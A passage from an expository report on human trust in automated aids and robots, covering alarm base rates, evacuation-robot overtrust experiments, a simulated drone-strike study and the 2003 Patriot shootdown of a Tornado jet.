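In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that an aid must be right about 70% of the time to be worth having. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) write in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that automation improves performance above this threshold and may harm it below. Experimenters now often consider this figure when choosing how reliable to make the aids they test.

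The figure is an average over different tasks, and workload can matter more than reliability. In the pilot experiment, both faulty alarms were nominally 60% reliable. Under high workload, pilots with either alarm detected fewer failures than pilots with none. Under low workload, when pilots had time to check the alarm, every group detected every failure, and pilots with a faulty alarm responded in about 3 seconds instead of 7.

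"60% reliable" also had an unusual meaning there, which was that the alarm made four errors for every ten real failures. The alarm whose errors were mostly false alarms sounded 12 times and was right 9 times, so a pilot who heard it had a 75% chance of finding a real failure. Other experimenters count every correct silence as a success, which can make a poor alarm look excellent. For example, if only 1 scene in 50 contains a threat, a detector that never sounds is right 98% of the time.

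### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 90% of threats and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless scenes, and 1 scene in 50 contains a threat. Among 1,000 scenes, 20 contain a threat, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless scenes, so only 18 of its 116 alarms (about 16%) are correct.

An alarm raises the probability of a threat from 2% to 16%, but most alarms are still false because threats are so rare. The absence of an alarm is very reliable, since only 2 of the 884 unflagged scenes contain a threat.

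With the same detector, an alarm is more likely to be correct when the base rate, the proportion of scenes that contain a threat, is higher.

| Scenes with a threat | Alarms that are right | Silences that hide a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 5 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 50 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 500 | 1.8% | 0.02% |

This helps to explain a complaint from users of American air-cargo screeners and bomb detectors, described in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015). Systems that do well in tests may raise so many false alarms in use that operators ignore them or switch them off. If half the items in a test are threats, nine alarms in ten will be right, but most of the same detector's alarms will be wrong on a route where threats are rare.

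Experiments rarely reproduce this situation. Yamani considers the error rates of about 30% in earlier drone experiments unrealistically high, but the pilots in the false-alarm group heard only one false alarm for every three real ones. The operator in this example hears more than five false alarms for every real one. A real detector may make far fewer errors than a laboratory one and still give its operator much more practice at ignoring alarms, because a larger share of them are false.

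A designer can make alarms more believable by requiring stronger evidence before the detector sounds. Under the bell-shaped distributions researchers usually assume, a detector of the same quality could cut false alarms from 10% of harmless scenes to 2%, but it would then catch only about 70% of threats, missing 6 of the 20 instead of 2. The operator would hear 34 alarms instead of 116, and about 42% of those 34 would be right. The looser setting therefore gives the operator about 20 extra checks for each additional threat it catches.

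### When ignoring alarms becomes under-reliance

If each check takes 30 seconds, an operator can check all 116 alarms in 58 minutes and find 18 threats, about one every three minutes. Checking the 884 scenes without an alarm would take more than seven hours and find two threats, so an operator with spare time should use it to check the alarms.

An operator with no time to spare may reasonably ignore the alarms. If a check always reveals the truth, the operator needs about 6.4 checks on average to find one threat. Ignoring the alarms is right if missing a threat does less harm than losing the other work those checks displace. This could be true if the "threats" are parked lorries that headquarters would like to count. If they are gunmen beside a convoy's route, ignoring the alarms is under-reliance, even though about five out of six alarms are false.

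The operator can also give an alarm some weight without fully obeying or ignoring it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a way to measure how much a person depends on an alarm, based on how much evidence of their own they require before reporting a threat. Someone who uses the alarm well requires less evidence after it sounds and more while it is quiet, so a vague shape may justify a report after an alarm but not during silence. The larger the difference between the two requirements, the more weight the person gives to the alarm.

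An operator who has learned on a quiet route that 16% of alarms are correct may rely on alarms too little when flying over a district where 1 scene in 5 contains a threat. There, 69% of alarms are correct, but the operator will expect a lower rate until enough real threats have turned up.

A run of false alarms is weak evidence that a detector has broken. When 16% of alarms are right and errors are independent, ten alarms in a row will all be false nearly one time in five. An operator who switches the detector off after ten false alarms will often disable one that works as designed.

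The student pilots are a clearer case of under-reliance. Three quarters of the alarms in the false-alarm group were real, yet that group detected 42% of failures, compared with 92% for pilots who had the same workload and no alarm. However busy they were, responding to those alarms so slowly seems unlikely to have been the best use of their time.

Successful alarms may not restore lost trust quickly. Yang, Schemanske and Searle asked 75 people to recognise pictures, first alone and then with an automated aid, and to rate their trust after each trial. Correct recommendations raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong, and wrong recommendations lowered it more when the final answer was also wrong. An alarm for a threat the operator has already spotted may therefore do little to restore trust, while a false alarm that leads to a wasted strike or diversion may damage it badly.

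### A graded alarm

A graded alarm uses different signals for strong and weak evidence, such as "warning" and "caution", so the operator can respond to some alarms and leave others. Suppose 40 of the 116 alarms in the example are red, 14 of them real, and the other 76 are amber, 4 of them real. An operator with 20 minutes can check all the red alarms and find 14 threats. With a yes-or-no alarm, the operator would have to pick 40 alarms at random and would find about six threats.

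Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which participants kept four simulated drones level and searched the drones' photographs for threats, using either a yes-or-no alarm or a graded one. *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) reports that a more transparent alarm may reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which operators start to reject an alarm after repeated false alarms. Robohub also reports that in an earlier experiment from the same project, people trusted very reliable aids too little and very unreliable ones too much.

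Adding more grades to an alarm doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared the two kinds of alarm in simulated baggage checks, where 30% of images contained a forbidden item. Higher alarm grades meant that a forbidden item was more likely. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, by design 89% of images marked "Danger" contained a forbidden item, compared with 43% marked "Warning", 22% marked "Possible safe" and 2% marked "Safe".

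Even so, people using the graded version of this detector were worse than the detector alone at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. Their sensitivity score, where 0 is guessing, was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the detector. People using the yes-or-no version did about 11% better than the detector. At 70% and 80% reliability, results with the two kinds of alarm did not differ significantly.

One possible explanation is that grading could add little at 90% reliability, because only 16 images in 100 received one of the two middle messages. The wording may still have encouraged people to second-guess a detector that was usually right. There were only six participants at each level of reliability, so the result supports little more than testing a graded alarm before buying it.

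### Which percentage to display

A designer can also tell operators how reliable the detector is, using any of several percentages. When the alarm sounds, the operator needs to know how likely a threat is now. For the detector in the example, that probability is 16%, the alarm's positive predictive value. When the detector is silent, the probability that there is no threat is 99.8%, the negative predictive value. The detector is also right 90% of the time overall, and it catches 90% of threats and clears 90% of harmless scenes, but the operator can't tell from these figures alone how likely a threat is when the alarm sounds.

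Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested these options on 60 students. In each ten-second trial, a participant used a joystick to keep a swarm of drones level and could switch to a second screen to look for a person in four photographs. A detector sounded "Danger" when it found someone. One group knew the detector's overall reliability, another its predictive values, and the third its hit rate (the share of threats it flags) and correct rejection rate (the share of harmless scenes it leaves unflagged). Each participant did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one.

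| | Overall reliability | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less reliable detector: figures shown** | 74% | 54% after an alarm, 92% after silence | 87% and 69% |
| Reported an alarm without checking | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Relied on silence without checking | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Total score out of 15 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| **More reliable detector: figures shown** | 90% | 78% after an alarm, 97% after silence | 93% and 89% |
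| Reported an alarm without checking | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Relied on silence without checking | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Total score out of 15 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

People shown the predictive values relied most on the alarm's silence. They and the people shown the overall reliability scored higher than those shown the hit and correct rejection rates, mainly because they kept the drones steadier. The display did not significantly affect trust, compliance or threat detection.

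Du and colleagues define compliance as reporting a threat without checking the photographs. This is stricter than the definition used by Wickens and colleagues, who count a pilot as highly compliant for looking at the gauges immediately after an alarm. The low compliance percentages therefore don't show that participants ignored the alarms.

Du and colleagues also treat the predictive values as the rates at which a person should trust the system, so that if 92% of silences are correct, a person should trust 92% of them. This can't be right if all silences look alike, because checking a random 8% of them would catch only about 8% of the missed threats. The operator should instead check either all of them or none, depending on how much effort a check takes.

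Under the scoring rules, much of the checking after alarms may have been sensible, although Du and colleagues regard it as unnecessary. A correct detection was worth up to 5 points. The less reliable detector missed threats in 2 of its 26 silences, so checking a silence could gain at most 0.4 points on average and was seldom worth leaving the joystick for. Of the same detector's 24 alarms, 11 were false, so checking an alarm could save up to 2.3 points on average, minus any points lost to the delay. Their main conclusion still holds, but for a different reason, which is that people who knew the predictive values checked where they could gain the most.

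Overall reliability did nearly as well as predictive values in this experiment, but 30% of the trials contained a threat. Overall reliability is far more misleading when threats are rare. An operator who knows only that the detector in the example is "90% right" may expect nine out of ten alarms to be real threats, when fewer than two will be.

The hit-rate group had an even harder problem because nobody told them how common threats were. Du and colleagues illustrate the mistake people can make with the example of an airport detector that catches 95% of threats and clears 95% of harmless bags. If 1 bag in 100 contains a threat, only 16% of the detector's alarms are correct, but many people would estimate 95%.

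To display a predictive value, someone has to estimate the base rate for the mission and revise it when the drones move, so a fixed label from the manufacturer is not enough. Du and colleagues also cite research in which people reason better with counts than with percentages. "About 18 of 116 alarms here are real" may therefore work better than "16%", though they did not test this comparison.

### Showing the operator what the AI sees

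A predictive value applies to alarms in general. To judge a single recommendation, the operator can use an explanation, as in the reconnaissance missions, or a direct view of the surroundings.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested such a view in a simulated Mars landing. Some participants first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms near the landing site and the required entry angle. All participants then studied charts of a planned descent and chose whether to land or abort. After seeing the recommendation of an "AI Mission Computer", they made a final decision.

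In one phase, with 90 participants, the computer was always right. Participants' final answers agreed with it around 90% of the time with or without the extra information, because those who lacked the information corrected their answers after seeing the recommendation. In the second phase, with another 90 participants, the computer was right 60% of the time and failed under particular weather conditions, which participants had to discover for themselves.

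There, people who had seen the surroundings were less likely to accept wrong advice, but they still agreed with it around 40% of the time. They also reported more effort and mental demand. Asking people to rate each chart as good, bad or uncertain did not significantly change how often they accepted wrong advice.

The experiment favoured this kind of display because the computer's failures depended on the weather, which the screen showed. A view of the surroundings would not have exposed a failure caused by, say, a faulty altitude sensor. Participants also had no time limit, whereas a drone operator is not watching the flight while studying the weather. Even so, participants followed a good deal of advice that they had the information to reject.

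### Robots that forecast their own success

An alarm reports a problem that a detector has already found. A robot can also estimate beforehand how likely it is to complete a task. Engineers call this proficiency self-assessment, and it gives the operator a chance to take over before anything goes wrong.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), people could let a robot cross a simulated grid by itself or control it themselves. Some robots gave no forecast, some gave random ones, and others gave forecasts based on their real chances of success. Tasks failed less often with informed forecasts than with none. People also followed the forecasts when choosing who should control the robot, so a badly informed forecast is dangerous.

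An operator deciding whether to take over from a robot needs to compare the robot's forecast with their own chance of success. If the forecast gives the robot a 60% chance of getting through a tunnel, an expert who would succeed 85% of the time should take the controls, but a novice who would succeed 40% of the time should not. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2026) makes the related criticism that robots usually assess a task by their own abilities without considering the operator's. It cites earlier work by Conlon and colleagues in which novices ignored a robot's stated confidence.

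Jiang and colleagues asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot that explored tunnels and eventually got stuck. Novices gave the robot less time to free itself before stepping in than more experienced people did. The statistical test treats four runs by the same person as if they came from four people, so this difference is less certain than reported. If the difference is real, novices could gain the most from a forecast such as "80% chance of getting free within a minute", provided they learn to use it.

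A forecast can also help an operator supervising several robots decide which one to watch. If three drones each estimate a 95% chance of completing their next leg and a fourth estimates 50%, the operator should watch the fourth, even though no alarm has sounded.

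## Evacuation robots: following a guide that has already failed

In the reconnaissance and drone experiments, people made many decisions with the same system and could learn how often it was wrong, but a person leaving a burning building makes one decision, usually about a robot they met a few minutes ago. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged such an emergency with a robot that had already lost its way, and everyone followed it. In the group's earlier computer simulation of an office fire, most people had refused to follow a robot that had already failed.

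### The staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tested 26 people in their main experiment. Participants earned $10 and did not know that there would be an emergency. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led each of them to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. For 13 people, the robot went straight there. For the other 13, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice.

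The participant then completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the participant opened the door to find the robot standing in the smoke, lit with red LEDs and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the participant had come in by was in another direction and had exit signs.

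All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 whose guide had just gone wrong. Thirteen is a small group, but if fewer than 75% of people would follow such a guide, all 13 would do so less than 2.5% of the time.

The researchers then tested more obvious failures on another 16 people. For several of them, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Gizmodo reports that two of the six squeezed past the furniture, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

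Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, report that 27 (93%) of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail "followed or stood by" it. The two exceptions are presumably the two who turned away from the dark room, so the 93% includes two people who stayed where they were.

### Was following the robot a mistake?

The 13 people in the main group had good reasons to follow the robot, so they were not clearly over-relying on it. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, and the robot was pointing to a real exit. Circling in the wrong room shows that a robot navigates badly, but it is weak evidence about whether it will point people to a safe exit.

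The study's best evidence of over-reliance comes from its smallest groups. The people who had just heard that the robot was broken had much better reason to doubt it than the others did. The dark room is the clearest case, because participants could see that the advice was bad. Four out of six still did not leave by the route they knew.

### The opposite result in simulations

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had used nearly the same script in a virtual office. Online participants followed a simulated robot to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A message then announced a fire alarm and gave them 30 seconds to get out. The robot was followed to an unmarked exit by 71% of participants who had taken the direct route and 24% of those who had taken the detour.

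*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two experiments in virtual mazes. Participants chose whether to use a robot guide in one maze, then chose again before a second. In one experiment they could earn a $1 bonus for getting out quickly, and in the other they had to beat a countdown to "survive". *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a later virtual evacuation in which the robot lost far fewer followers after a mistake.

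| Experiment | Followed after good guidance | Followed after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with a money bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Maze with a survival countdown | 97% | 50% |
| Virtual office | 71% | 24% |
| Later virtual evacuation | 75% | 60% |
| Real building with smoke | 100% | 100% |

The maze figures cover only people who had used the robot in the first maze.

People also followed the robot that had made no mistake more often in the real building, where nobody ignored it, than in the virtual office, where 29% did. Any explanation therefore has to cover why people in the real building followed robots in general, as well as why they forgave one that had failed.

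### Competing explanations

Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress may narrow people's attention to the most obvious route, and cite earlier research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted instructions. However, participants gave the staged fire low scores for realism, according to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. Some said they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. In the mazes, the survival countdown made people less forgiving of a bad guide than the money bonus did. Stress remains a possible explanation, because a countdown on a screen may not produce real fear, but a pretend threat with a time limit is not enough to make people follow a bad guide.

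*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) proposes that people in danger may also be glad to share responsibility with a robot. This explanation has the same weakness, since it depends on people feeling they are in danger.

A robot in the room may be harder to refuse than one on a screen. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot beside them told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. They also cite Salem and colleagues, whose participants carried out a robot's odd request even after it had made errors. Neither experiment involved an emergency, so people can comply this way without urgency. But the robot, surroundings, instructions and participants all differed between the virtual office and the real one, so comparing the two can't show how much the robot's physical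 presence mattered.

Georgia Tech suggested that the robot became an "authority figure". The simulated robot in the virtual office also carried signs identifying it as an emergency guide, so the label alone cannot explain the difference. People comply even with robots that have no official role. Booth and colleagues had a robot ask people outside a locked student dormitory to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time. Individuals did so about 80% of the time when the robot was disguised as a food delivery robot. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

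Unlike Booth's participants, the evacuees knew they were in an experiment, and several told the researchers that they had attributed the risk to it. Someone who believes this has little to lose by following the robot, and may think the researchers want them to. That would explain why people followed a robot they had just heard was broken. But the virtual participants were obviously safe too, and most of them abandoned the guide that had taken a detour. Feeling safe therefore doesn't explain why the evacuees followed the robot unless they also had some sense of what the researchers expected.

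The instructions may explain the difference. In the virtual office, participants got a message that they could take any path without affecting their payment. In the mazes, the program prompted them to say whether they wanted the robot. Nothing indicates that anyone told the people in the real building that they had a choice. Few of them noticed the exit sign, whereas most of those in the virtual office who did not follow the robot went to a nearby marked exit, so they had seen an alternative.

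Someone who notices only one exit isn't really choosing to trust the robot. Wagner and colleagues accept that the experiment may therefore not have met their conditions for trust, which include having a choice. Although 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it, the researchers think these participants inferred their trust afterwards from what they had done.

The best-supported explanation is that people didn't notice another way out, which fits both the survey answers and the difference in instructions. But this can't fully explain their behavior, because everyone had walked in through another door a few minutes earlier, and four of the six people sent to the dark room did not go back to that door.

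### Later evacuation experiments

In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with physical robots. They tested 112 people, alone and in groups, and report that 95.28% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 would.

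*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) used a procedure similar to the one from 2016, but without a staged mistake. A robot leads the person to a desk, and when the alarm sounds four minutes later, it directs them to an unfamiliar exit. These experiments confirm that people readily follow a physical robot, but they don't test whether people would still follow one that had failed. The evidence on failed guides in real buildings still comes mainly from the 29 people tested in 2016.

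The gap between simulated and physical evacuations appeared again. Nayyar and colleagues tested both a robot that leads people all the way and a "handoff" system, in which robots stand at junctions and each points to the next. In Wagner's simulation, at most 27% of people followed the handoff robots. In the physical experiments, about five people in total across both systems refused to follow the robots.

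Other people's behavior may affect whether evacuees follow a robot more than the robot's record does. In Wagner's simulation, 75% followed a leading robot that had made no mistake, but only 45% did so when a crowd ran the other way. When the robot had made a mistake and the crowd ran the other way, fewer than 12% followed the robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) also reports that most people in a simulation follow the crowd, and describes plans for a physical test in which actors ignore the robot. In the 2016 experiment, each participant met the robot alone and so had nobody else to copy.

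A robot that has made a mistake can persuade people to follow it again. In the virtual office, an apology or a promise to do better made no clear difference when given immediately after the detour. When given during the emergency, the same messages raised the share of people who followed the robot to about the level for the robot that had gone straight to the room. "This exit is closer" also worked, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one and participants did not check. These results exclude the 29% of participants who could not later identify the message.

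*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) also found that explanations made people in a simulation more willing to follow a robot against the crowd. In the reconnaissance missions, useful explanations gave people evidence about the building, which helped them reject bad recommendations. An apology gives no evidence about an exit, so it can make people more likely to follow the robot without helping them judge when to follow it.

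*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment that could separate some of the competing explanations. The robot tells participants they are free to go anywhere and lets them practise leaving by any exit. In the next building it makes two obvious navigation errors, and then a gunman attacks. The robot recommends hiding instead of using the nearby exits, and finally leads them towards a distant exit near the gunman. For a comparison group, the robot switches off when the attack begins, which shows what people do without advice.

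If participants still follow the robot after practising with the exits, not recognising the alternatives is a much weaker explanation for their behaviour. The 2023 paper reports that participants took the simulated attack seriously, but doesn't give the share who followed the robot.

### Bystanders and trained operators

Unlike an evacuee, who cannot control the robot and has to choose between its directions and their own intuition, an operator can take the controls, consult a map and remember how the robot did on earlier missions, usually without being in danger. The 2017 maze paper cites experiments by Desai and colleagues in which operators typically stopped using a robot's autonomous modes after it performed poorly, the opposite of what the evacuees did. The 93% and 100% figures from the staged fire therefore don't indicate how often an operator would follow a faulty robot.

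Training does not always stop people from deferring to a machine that is wrong. Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* (2015) reports that Patriot anti-missile crews deferred to the system's analysis in 2003 when it misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles.

Experience with a reliable robot can also make an operator less watchful. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day they chose between an excursion and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. They checked less often as the robot kept working, and in the fourth week it failed on three days in a row. Checking somewhat less often was reasonable after three weeks without a fault, but one check every three days would apparently have been enough to save the cat. An operator could likewise set the interval between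 checks by how quickly an undetected failure would do serious harm, however good the robot's record is.

The finding about attention probably applies to operators too. Someone who sees a single highlighted route on a screen may never consider another, just as few evacuees noticed the exit sign. Software could show the main alternatives beside the robot's choice, or ask the operator to pick a route before showing the robot's.

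The staged fire also suggests that a verbal warning about a fault offers little protection. The experimenter said the robot had broken down, but minutes later it was lit up and pointing to an exit. If a team knows that a robot's camera is faulty, the software should withhold recommendations that depend on it, so the operator doesn't have to remember the briefing. If it can't, the warning should appear next to the recommendation when the operator has to decide. The virtual office experiment supports this timing only indirectly, because it tested when to give apologies and promises, not warnings.

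Wagner recommends that evacuation robots look and act authoritative, because many people assume a fire alarm is false and stay where they are. That is sensible for a robot whose main task is to get people moving, but a commanding manner in a robot that advises an operator would make bad recommendations as persuasive as good ones.

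## Simulated drone strikes and real air defence: reversing a judgement on whether to fire

Following a bad robot in an evacuation mostly endangers the evacuee, but an operator who accepts a wrong target identification may kill someone else. Researchers at the University of California, Merced, and Pennsylvania State University built a simulated drone mission to measure how often people reverse their identification of a target when a robot disagrees. The real cases in this section are from 2003, when American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their system had classified as missiles.

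### A robot that answered at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to direct an armed drone over 12 places. At each place, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemy fighters and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

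A robot then gave its own answer. The participant answered and rated their confidence again, and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so withdrawing every time was not a safe option.

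The robot introduced itself as programmed to process such images, but said that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were the participant's. It did not actually process the images. It agreed with the participant's first answer in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether that answer was correct. Nobody told participants during the mission whether they had been right.

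Participants in the first experiment, mostly students, worked with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. The robot's physical presence made no difference to how often they reversed their answers. The second experiment took place online.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
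| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Initial confidence of people who kept their answer despite disagreement | 66 | 67 |
| Initial confidence of people who reversed their answer | 49 | 50 |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time, so the harm was confined to trials where it disagreed. Over all trials in the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72% to 63%.

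People were selective about which answers they reversed. If their first answers were also right 72.1% of the time when the AI disagreed, the first experiment's figures imply that they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

The final accuracy of 41.3% in the second experiment is harder to believe. If 65.0% of first answers were right and 67.3% were reversed, accuracy would fall that low only if people reversed right answers more often than wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite, which would put final accuracy at 45% or more. The reversal rate does not depend on the 41.3% figure.

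When the robot disagreed with them, the online participants reversed 68% of their answers if it was an animated humanoid, 69% if it was a talking machine with cameras, and 65% if it was the same machine giving its answers in a text box. Making the robot look less human would therefore have prevented very few of these reversals.

### Was it unreasonable to switch?

Participants' initial confidence in the first experiment averaged 55. If that means a 55% chance of being right, a participant should switch whenever they believe that the robot is right more than 55% of the time and that its errors are independent of their own. For example, if they believe it is right 70% of the time, its disagreement lowers the chance that their first answer was right from 55% to 34%.

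The confidence scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely", so a rating of 55 was not strictly a probability. Participants may also have underestimated themselves, since they were right 72.1% of the time. Someone who knew this should have switched only if the robot was right more often than they were.

Participants in the second experiment thought the robot was better at the task than they were, rating its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Those who rated the robot higher relative to themselves reversed their judgements more often. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent also reversed more often. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people switched at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not only to conform. However, people gave these ratings after the mission, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed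 it.

The belief was reasonable at first, because software can easily tell a tick from a tilde, and can remember eight of them even more easily. The robot's warning that it could make mistakes didn't help much, since it would apply equally to a robot that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have noticed something was wrong because the robot disagreed with them half the time, but that much disagreement is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. A person who is right 72% of the time would disagree with an independent robot that is right 90% of the time in about four of 12 trials on average. Six or more disagreements would occur by chance about one time in six. A person who thinks they are right only 55% of the time would expect five or six disagreements with the same robot.

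The mistake was therefore in what people believed about the robot, and no feedback during the mission could correct it. Giving their own answer before hearing the robot's did not protect them either. A short test on 20 practice images with known answers would have worked better. A robot that is right 90% of the time gets at least 16 right in about 96% of such tests, while one that answers at random does so less than 1% of the time.

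Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets. The task tests memory for a symbol, and the photograph that reappears contains no evidence about who is there. A real analyst could enlarge the image or ask for another. The participants were students and online volunteers, so the 58% and 67% are not estimates of how often a trained drone crew would give way.

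### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In a larger study, participants could check the evidence for themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as their own side's or an enemy's from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

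People switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice in a two-way choice contradicts the first answer about half the time, so they may have switched in up to 46% of disagreements, not far below the 58% in the first drone experiment.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on people's background in AI, which they measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background switched after AI advice in 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as under-reliance among people who know almost nothing about AI, over-reliance among those who know a little, and roughly appropriate reliance among those who know a lot.

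The switching rate alone can't show this, because it counts good and bad switches together. Participants were right in only 53% of practice rounds, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer to a tested adviser's. Better evidence comes from the people who had done poorly in practice. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the switches were from a wrong answer to the right one, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Experience with AI thus seems to have helped these people choose when to follow it.

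People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised switching by less than 2 percentage points on average, although it had more effect on people who already trusted AI.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the comparison group. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

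This difference is probably real. Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets were right more often in practice (77% versus 52%), so they probably had more chances to be misled. But the study doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets also knew more about AI, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from over-reliance did not reduce under-reliance. The 45% figure is doubtful. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public. Those are close to the totals for all easier trials with AI advice, which should be about 524 and 1,560. If they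 counted all of these, a participant who first answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept their answer would be recorded as rejecting correct advice.

### The Tornado: one minute and a missing reply

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot air defence system tracked it and displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The missile appeared to be coming straight at the Patriot crew. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

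According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their main check was "identification friend or foe", a radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, but the Tornado did not reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The aircraft might have answered a second, unencrypted type of signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

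The Patriot computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for the classification, so the silence gave the crew less independent evidence than it seemed to. The other criteria were loose enough that a Tornado descending to land met them, because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the known threat from Iraq.

Two other sources of evidence could have helped: other units and the aircraft's own track. Other units had a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry also found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

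Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Even so, the crew could have spent part of their minute watching the track, provided they still fired in time to stop a missile. But according to the inquiry, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

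### The F/A-18: an order that nobody meant as "fire"

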